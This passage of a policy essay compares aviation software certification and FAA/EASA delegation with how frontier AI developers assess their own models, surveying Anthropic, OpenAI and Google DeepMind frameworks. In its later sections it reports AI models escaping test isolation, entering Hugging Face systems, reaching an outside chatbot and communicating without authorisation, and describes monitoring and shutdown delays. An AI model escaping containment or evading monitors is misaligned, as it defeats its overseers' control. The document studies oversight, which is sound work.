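Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, counts three more objectives with independence at each level from A to D, but its figures follow the same pattern.

Level A has only two more objectives than level B but requires independence for 12 more. At levels C and D, only the quality assurance objectives, which cover whether the team followed its plans and standards, require independence. A programmer may therefore test their own code at those levels.

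IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require the assessor to be more independent of the developers as the danger rises. DO-178C mostly keeps the required degree of independence the same and applies it to more checks. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper by another maker of testing tools, summarises the official guidance as requiring neither a different company nor a different reporting line. This is a low degree of independence, close to level I1 in ISO 26262, where a different person is enough, and it applies even to software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Quality assurance staff need more independence because they must have the authority to make the team correct the problems they find.

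One objective is that the finished software complies with its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. At levels A and B, someone other than the code's author must write the tests for these requirements.

Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when two airspeed sensors disagree by more than 20 knots for 2 seconds. The programmer takes this to mean 2 seconds in total and writes a counter that never resets. Several brief disagreements during a flight could then add up to 2 seconds and trigger a false warning. If the programmer also writes the test, it may consist of one unbroken disagreement of 2 seconds, which the software passes. Another engineer, who reads the requirement as 2 seconds without a break, also tests a series of shorter disagreements, and the software fails. The two engineers then have to ask which meaning was intended.

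According to LDRA, the separation is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. A company may use a software tool in place of the second person if the tool provides an equivalent check. But neither arrangement helps much if the requirement itself is wrong. If pilots need the warning after half a second but the requirement specifies a different time, two engineers can agree that the software meets the requirement even though it is unsafe. Somebody also has to judge whether the requirements make the aircraft safe, and in aviation the state makes the final decision.

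### The finding of compliance and the type certificate

The applicant must show that a design meets each rule, and the authority then makes a finding of compliance, a formal decision that the design meets the rule. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the FAA issues a type certificate once it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations. The FAA can run any tests it considers necessary or require the applicant to run them.

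The FAA and the company first settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the aircraft must meet. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2005) governs this process for new and changed designs. The list normally contains the rules in force when the company applied. If the design has a novel feature that those rules do not address, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company can also ask for an exemption or propose a different way to reach an equivalent level of safety.

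Next, the company and the FAA agree on the means of compliance for each rule, such as a flight test, a calculation or an inspection. For software, the company usually proposes DO-178C and submits a plan that explains how it will meet the standard's objectives. The FAA's *CPI Guide* divides a project into five phases and puts compliance planning before implementation, so the company should know what evidence the FAA will accept before producing most of it. Frontier AI, which still lacks agreed audit criteria, has no comparable step.

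The authority, or someone acting for it, typically reviews the software in four stages. The first review covers the plans, while they are still easy to change. The second takes place once the team has written a good part of the requirements, design and code, and the third once it has done a good part of the testing. The last covers the finished software and any unresolved problems. Reviewers work from samples. They may pick one requirement, such as the one for the airspeed warning, and trace it through the design and code to the test and its result.

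The type certificate covers only the design. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues if the aircraft conforms to the certified design and is in a condition for safe operation. An airline therefore cannot put a new type into service based only on the manufacturer's assurance. An assessor under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 can only make a recommendation, whereas in aviation the company needs the state's approval.

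### Individual designees and the Organization Designation Authorization

The U.S. Code allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates to a "qualified private person", as Congress has permitted since 1958. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and it can reconsider and reverse a delegate's actions.

Some delegates are individual engineers. According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER)*, a company representative may approve technical data, or recommend that the FAA approve it, only for their own employer, while a consultant representative is self-employed. Each representative's letter of appointment specifies what they may approve. Under the FAA's *DER Charts*, for example, an acoustics specialist may recommend approval of a final noise report but not approve it.

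The FAA can also delegate to a whole company through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it set up with *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). The company forms a unit of at least two people, who make findings on the FAA's behalf under an FAA-approved procedures manual. They may be employees, contractors or consultants of the company, or work for one of its suppliers. The company pays them, and an FAA team supervises their delegated work.

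An administrator runs the unit and must report to a manager senior enough to keep undue pressure away from it, according to a requirement quoted in *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the law firm Adams and Reese. Federal regulations in the eCFR also require the company to give unit members sufficient authority and to keep their other duties from interfering with their work for the FAA.

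The FAA keeps some findings for itself, and no unit member may issue a certificate until the FAA has made them. The FAA also normally issues the type certificate for a new airliner. It decides on the certification basis, special conditions and exemptions, so a delegate can find that a design meets a rule but cannot change or waive the rule.

### Why authorities delegate

The FAA says it lacks the resources to do all the certification work of a growing industry, so it delegates routine tasks to let its own staff concentrate on safety-critical questions and new technology. In its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004), the FAA proposed the ODA programme partly to increase efficiency. Its latest ODA order favours organisations over individuals for a similar reason. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a trade association notice, quotes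 the FAA's view that organisations are more efficient to manage than many individual designees.

The FAA was short of expertise as well as staff. In *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA was delegating up to 95 percent of certification activities to manufacturers. The FAA had not defined which critical activities its own staff should take part in, and its training had not kept up with advances in aircraft technology. Manufacturers' engineers often knew more about a new system than the officials who had to approve it. People now cite a similar gap in expertise to argue against outside assessment of frontier AI. Aviation authorities responded to the gap by using the companies' experts while keeping the legal power to decide.

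Delegation works only if the authority has enough knowledge and staff of its own to recognise a delegate's poor judgement. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked an effective method for determining how many staff it needed to oversee companies with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA had delegated because it was short of staff, and the same shortage made the delegates harder to supervise.

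### The European design organisation approval

In Europe, a company that wants a type certificate for an airliner must first hold a design organisation approval from EASA. Regulation (EU) No 748/2012 requires the company to have a system for controlling its design work, including independent checking of the evidence that the design meets the rules. Compliance verification engineers do this checking. The company selects, employs and pays them under procedures that EASA has accepted.

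EASA's guidance defines a verification engineer's independence much as DO-178C does. The engineer who checks a compliance document must not have created its data, but may work alongside the people who did. Suppose a structural engineer calculates that a wing can bear the required load. A verification engineer from the same office could check the calculation's method, its assumptions and the rule it is meant to satisfy, then sign the document. The head of the design organisation eventually signs a declaration that the whole design complies.

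A member of an American ODA unit makes findings on behalf of the state, whereas a European verification engineer remains a representative of the company. EASA chooses which parts of the company's evidence to examine and accepts the rest without further verification. It looks more closely where the design is novel or complex, where a mistake would be more dangerous, or where the company has less experience or a poorer record. These factors resemble the ones that call for more independence under IEC 61508, but EASA uses them to decide how much the state should check.

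An approved company can classify its own design changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones. EASA issues the type certificate and decides on most major changes. It can also restrict or withdraw the company's approval, which would make it hard for the company to bring out new designs.

EASA charges applicants for certification, so part of its income comes from the companies it judges. But the fee does not depend on the result, and a European manufacturer cannot take its application to a more lenient authority. The FAA relies mainly on public money.

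### What the 2020 reform changed

In October 2018 Congress moved the FAA towards more delegation by requiring it to "delegate fully" each function in a company's procedures manual, unless an inspection or other investigation showed that safety called for a limit. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act deleted the duty to delegate fully, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

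It also limited what the FAA may delegate. If the failure of a feature on an airliner could have hazardous or catastrophic results, the FAA must first review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour in its safety case. A delegate may make the finding of compliance or review the safety assessment only after that, except in routine matters. One such assumption might be that pilots will recognise a fault and react within a few seconds. If it is too optimistic, it can lower the level of scrutiny, as the carmaker's assumption about drivers can.

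Manufacturers must now also disclose to the FAA any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, and report later changes that would materially alter what they disclosed. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Other changes concern the unit members. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member at companies that design aircraft, engines or other aviation equipment, and the U.S. Code forbids the FAA to delegate this approval to the company. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer can face a civil penalty for interfering with a member's delegated work. Unit members at the largest manufacturers have FAA advisers, and no company may forbid a member to contact the FAA.

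The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022) treats conflicting duties as interference even if nobody intended them to influence the member. A pay cut or a transfer to another site can count as reprisal. Under this notice, a company had to survey its unit members anonymously every year about any unreported interference they knew of, and pass each allegation to the FAA within two business days. The company then investigated the allegation itself, so a member who complained depended first on an inquiry by their employer. The FAA reviewed any conclusion that no interference had taken place.

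The notice expired in 2023, but the current order, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), also bans interference. Under this order, continuing checks replace the periodic inspection audit, according to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025). The FAA plans these checks over one to four years, depending on a company's performance and the complexity of its authorisation. It rates the risk of each delegated function partly by the number of unresolved corrective actions. This directs scarce staff to known problems, but unreported problems do not raise the rating.

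### The seven questions for a company employee acting for the FAA

The following answers apply to an employee in the ODA unit of an American airliner manufacturer.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who manages them? | The company, although an FAA team supervises their delegated work |
| Who pays? | The company |
| Who chose them? | The company selects them, and the FAA must approve new members |
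| What may they see? | The company's internal evidence on the matters they judge |
| Who picks the methods? | The company proposes the means of compliance and the FAA must accept them |
| Who controls publication? | The company and the FAA; the employee has no right to publish findings |
| Can they stop a release? | They can refuse to make a finding, which holds up approval unless the FAA overrules them |

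This employee is no more independent in management and pay than a carmaker's central safety office. But the FAA can remove them from the role, their manager cannot lawfully pressure them, and the company cannot obtain the certificate while a required finding is missing. An internal reviewer at an AI developer could have the same salary and access without any of these protections.

The 2020 act also required an expert panel to review companies that design and build airliners under an ODA, to test how well the protections work. The panel's members had to come from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines and other ODA companies. By majority vote, the panel could enter a company's premises, inspect unredacted records and interview employees. The FAA had to publish the panel's report, with any dissenting views, within five days of receiving it.

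The panel's February 2024 report on Boeing found that the company's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members through their salaries and furlough rankings. This suggests that a legal ban on interference had not fully offset the employer's control over pay and job security. However, the finding concerns one company and does not establish that pay altered any particular safety judgement.

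## What frontier AI frameworks say about who judges the evidence

Neither the United States nor the European Union issues AI models anything like an aircraft's type certificate, so the developer's own framework largely determines who tests the model, who judges the results and who may release it.

Anthropic sets out its rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents, including the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European law, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework in September 2025.

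| | Who runs the tests | Who writes the risk judgement | Who approves release | Outside review of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Its own staff, and outsiders "as appropriate" | Its own experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Compulsory in two situations, otherwise voluntary |
| OpenAI (2025–2026) | Its own staff; outsiders also test the most capable models before public release | OpenAI, with recommendations from an internal advisory group | Company leadership, under the oversight of a board committee | Outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate"; a pilot of deeper assessments began in November 2026 |
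| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Its own staff, who may bring in outsiders | Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Optional |

All three companies write their own risk judgements and make their own release decisions. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, likewise left the release decision to a leadership team. xAI may lack even internal separation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls Elon Musk's remark that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, xAI has no safety unit that could serve as an independent department in IEC's sense.

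### When Anthropic must seek outside review

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

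After that decision they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision. That argument holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

This arrangement would not meet level I3 of ISO 26262, because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and the chief executive manages everyone involved.

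Outside review of a report is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

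Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its policy has no equivalent of the I3 review that ISO requires for every hazard analysis. The decision is also becoming harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. This implies that its models were still below the threshold, in which case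 any outside review of the report was voluntary.

Anyone who conducts such a review must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on AI developers. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. They may publish their criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review, as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

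Reviewers have much narrower access than an assessor under IEC 61508. Anthropic promises them the report and some time for follow-up questions, but does not promise that they can test the model or inspect the underlying records. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Because the report covers models already in use, a reviewer who rejected its argument would usually do so after release.

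About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under ISO 26262, this would be an audit, because the third party does not judge whether the models are safe.

### OpenAI's safety reviews and outside testers

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage.

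This group consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. It recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, reports that the committee's chair testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

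Outside evaluators test OpenAI's most capable models before public release, but OpenAI decides what their results mean. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the decision on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", of which outside tests are one part. OpenAI then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and outside experts contribute to this record "as available and appropriate". That wording lets OpenAI reach its conclusion without them, whereas a company needs an assessor to claim conformity with IEC 61508.

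Self-assessment can produce results that are unwelcome to the developer. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at that level. The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and it was also up to OpenAI to judge whether those safeguards were sufficient. This one case does not show how many more unwelcome results a more independent assessor would have reached.

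Who does this work inside OpenAI is partly in dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Where these specialists work within the company matters less for independence than whether the head of safety reports to someone who is also responsible for the launch.

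Two days before the November document, OpenAI announced pilot assessments by four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The pilots are closer to assessment than the testing before release is, but OpenAI can end a pilot without changing its framework.

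### How twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each developer on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

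The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent.

The gap between common and best practice was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20 percent, but a company that combined the best governance commitments of all twelve would have scored 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of risk analysis for frontier AI have yet to be invented. If so, low scores on governance are harder to excuse than low scores on risk analysis.

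Some of the lowest scores were on the criteria closest to independence. Only Anthropic documented a post similar to an executive risk officer, so the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. Both criteria concern people inside the company, so a developer could satisfy them and still judge all its own evidence. An executive risk officer may also take part in the decisions that need checking, as the duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer show.

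Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and often did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. An outside reader cannot easily tell whether a company has kept such a promise.

The percentages depend on SaferAI's view of what a good framework contains, and different weights could change the ranking. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by a group that included some of the same researchers. The study also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's latest documents. The zeros are more robust than the overall scores because a zero means that a commitment was missing and does not depend on fine distinctions of quality.

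### The safety engineers' objection and the developers' reasons

Stelling and colleagues argue for independent oversight by pointing to other high-risk industries, where such mechanisms "help prevent commercial pressures from overriding safety considerations". They expect the lack of such oversight to matter more as models become more capable and competition intensifies.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West raised a broader objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers assess nuclear and defence systems against levels of risk that society has come to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over the decision about how much risk to human life is acceptable, and that this decision should be made democratically. They use the term "safety revisionism" for the industry's replacement of established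 safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. Their main concern was the military use of AI, but the argument also applies to a developer that sets its own threshold and then judges whether its model has crossed it.

An outside assessor would answer only part of this objection. If nobody outside the company has agreed on an acceptable level of risk, the assessor must either adopt the company's threshold or set their own. An assessor who adopts the company's threshold checks its reasoning but does not question its values. If the assessor sets the threshold, the decision moves from a company executive to an expert who is also unelected.

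Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. For now it treats outside review as an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. The car industry had no qualification scheme for assessors either, yet ISO 26262 required independent assessment at its highest levels. A lack of established assessors is a good reason to start with modest expectations, but the car industry's experience suggests that it need not delay requiring independent assessment.

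OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This complexity explains why an assessor could not simply work through a checklist, but not why the developer should judge the evidence. Under IEC 61508, complexity and novelty are reasons for more independence.

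Confidentiality is another reason. Anthropic redacts its public reports to remove trade secrets and information that could help an attacker. But it is willing to show most of this material to an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality, so secrecy restricts the public more than an outside assessor.

Anthropic also raises competition, saying that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument is about the disadvantage of adding safeguards and accepting delays. A 30-day review with no power to stop a release would put the company at much less of a disadvantage, although a damning review could still hurt it commercially. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

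### What IEC 61508 would require for a claim about biological weapons

A developer might claim that a model is safe to release because its safeguards prevent people with basic technical training from using it to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a risk level for models that could give such people substantial help.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths. IEC's consequence table sets no numerical boundary between category C (several deaths) and category D (very many deaths), so 50 deaths could arguably fall into either.

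Category D always requires an independent organisation, and category C requires one for a novel or complex system, which a frontier model clearly is, so the choice between them makes no difference here. Category D certainly applies to claims about entirely new weapons, because Anthropic's threshold for these refers to events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

The developer could not lower the requirement by arguing that an attack is unlikely, because the requirement in this table depends only on the consequence. It could still use its own employees if their unit were separate enough. Anthropic's chief executive could not qualify, and a group of company leaders such as OpenAI's does not look separate either. An outside reviewer working under Anthropic's terms would probably qualify, but the company would need one for every such claim, including claims about models below the automated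 research threshold.

IEC 61508 also requires at least one assessment before the hazard is present. For misuse by the public, that means before release, but other hazards can arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An assessment timed for a public launch would not have covered that model.

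The comparison has a serious weakness, because IEC 61508 applies to safety functions and a general-purpose model has none. For the biological claim, the nearest equivalent of the chemical plant's shutdown valve is a classifier, a program that blocks dangerous requests. Unlike pressure, the danger of a request can't be measured with an instrument, and an attacker can rephrase the request or spread it over several conversations. The classifier may then work as specified and still let the attacker through.

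OpenAI has one mechanism that resembles a safety function, a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. But a person or a monitoring system must first recognise that the model is misbehaving. In September 2026, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a faulty network setting. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. An engineer could assign a SIL to the shutdown, but hardly to the recognition that must precede it.

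If a developer's claim to have prevented a mass-casualty attack is wrong, the relevant consequence for choosing a category is the attack. A developer might also object that IEC's table refers to the typical consequence of a failure, and that when a classifier fails, a curious student usually reads something the filter should have blocked. That would put the claim in category A or below. The objection is fair for a single blocked question, but not for a claim to have prevented an attack.

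The consequence table transfers better than the table by SIL because it also covers the hazard analysis, which engineers do before defining any safety function. It is a reasonable analogy for how independent the assessor should be, but it does not include a standard for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that has never claimed conformity with IEC 61508 also breaks no rule by ignoring it.

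### The gap between policy and practice

A published framework is good evidence of what a company has bound itself to do. It also has some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that writes "may" instead of "will" therefore makes fewer commitments that it could be fined for breaking. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

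Developers can also change their frameworks quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, and it revised the new policy four times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original Preparedness Framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

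thezvi no longer reads such documents literally. He expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the danger is obvious. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it leaves outsiders unable to predict them from the text.

A developer can also do more than its policy requires. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was below the threshold for automated research. It still gave METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, non-public material for a review of its argument that the risk from such research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that argument.

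## Internal safety oversight as a substitute for outside assessment

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 sometimes allow a company's own staff to act as assessors, so internal oversight could in principle replace outside assessment of frontier models. For this to work, a developer's safety bodies would need to be separate enough from the people whose work they judge, and they would need to catch serious problems in practice.

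### Who appoints the safety bodies, and what they can stop

| Body | Who appoints it | Whom it answers to | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Company leadership | Recommends safeguards, which leadership can reject |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | That board | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's policy does not specify | Shares the final decision with the chief executive | Approves releases |
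| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | Nobody in the company | Must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the marginal risk argument |
| Anthropic's Stress-Testing team | Anthropic, as their employer | Anthropic's management | None |
| Google DeepMind's two safety councils | Google DeepMind, whose executives lead them | Company leadership | Can withhold approval of a safety case |

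Under OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework, company leadership chose the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. That would give the group real power, but its members would still be company leaders chosen by other company leaders.

The Safety and Security Committee has a stronger position because it belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. But OpenAI presents important changes to its governance framework to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval.

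At Anthropic, one person holds several roles that an engineering company would normally separate. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the scaling policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, approves releases under it and receives reports of violations. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Some protections limit the officer's power. Under Anthropic's current policy, staff can also report a violation, anonymously if they wish, to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports.

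The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company, chose their own successors and would eventually select a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's main power is to choose board members, which is a slow way to influence the release of a particular model.

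The Stress-Testing team looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's own safety arguments. It reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic showed it the redacted passages of a risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. But the scaling policy requires only "comprehensive internal feedback" and does not mention the team, so Anthropic could dissolve it without breaking the policy.

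According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Google DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council, and co-founder Shane Legg led its AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks. Under the company's September 2025 framework, a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind's executives can therefore stop a release, but they don't need anyone outside the company to agree before they allow one.

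### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise their internal oversight into "three lines of defence", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who build and run the products, who manage the risks of their own work. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set rules and monitor whether the first line follows them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two work and reports to the board so that the executives it audits cannot suppress its findings.

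Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he argued that auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practices.

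In this model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Stress-Testing team belong roughly to the second line. The Safety and Security Committee and the Long-Term Benefit Trust resemble the board that internal auditors would report to. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores for internal audit, which indicates that the auditors themselves are mostly missing. A committee of directors can halt a release, but somebody must first tell it that something is wrong, and the executives who want the release control much of what it hears. Anthropic partly fills this gap by regularly reviewing how it implements its policy, in addition to the yearly outside check on procedure.

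Experience in banking suggests that a third line is useful but not enough, since many banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), proposed treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line, in close contact with the internal auditors. Schuett likewise presents internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

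### Separate management, resources and release authority

IEC's note on internal units and level I3 of ISO 26262 both call for assessors to have separate management and resources from the developers. I3 also requires assessors to be independent of whoever authorizes the release. Google DeepMind's councils approve releases themselves, so they do not meet I3, and neither does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

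The Stress-Testing team is the closest to an assessor in the engineers' sense, because it writes a judgement on the safety argument and does not approve releases. However, its independence is weakened because it ultimately reports to Anthropic's chief executive, who does approve them. The Trust is independent of management but has no role as an assessor. Anthropic could probably come close to I3 without hiring an outside firm if the team reported to the Trust and had a budget that the chief executive could not cut.

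Control over a safety team's resources has already caused a dispute at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's team for the long-term safety of advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This is one side's account, but it comes from a senior insider and describes the kind of dependence that IEC's note excludes.

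Neither standard addresses share ownership. Employees of AI developers commonly receive part of their pay in company stock, so an internal reviewer with separate management and budget can still lose money if a release is delayed. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so an employee with $1 million of stock at the offer price gained $170,000 that day. If Anthropic extended its ban on financial interests from outside reviewers to internal ones, few of its employees could serve as reviewers.

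A shared financial interest can also weaken an oversight body that has full legal power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees may have had other motives, and the dispute was not about releasing a particular model. But a safety committee that wanted to block a launch could face the same pressure from staff.

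### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

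The press linked the second pause to two different events. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected it with unexpected behaviour by AI agents towards government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites an incident report in which OpenAI attributed the pause to a separate escape on 20 September, in which a research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI later decided to end internet access during frontier training.

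The pauses are good evidence that a developer can put safety ahead of its schedule. An eleven-day halt for OpenAI's most capable models is a serious delay in a close race, and no outside assessor had to order it. However, both pauses came after models had reached systems they were not supposed to reach, and no outside body had to agree that the new safeguards were adequate before training resumed.

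OpenAI also missed an earlier chance to act. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar notes that OpenAI admitted one of its internal teams had observed unauthorised communication by the models as early as late May. Nobody escalated it as significant. A committee with the power to halt the work could not act on the warning if it never received it. An outside assessor might have missed the same signs, but someone whose job was to examine anomalies would have had a reason to ask about them.

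### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological misuse did not run on any traffic from the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on its models. According to figures from the report cited by both The Next Web and a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for.

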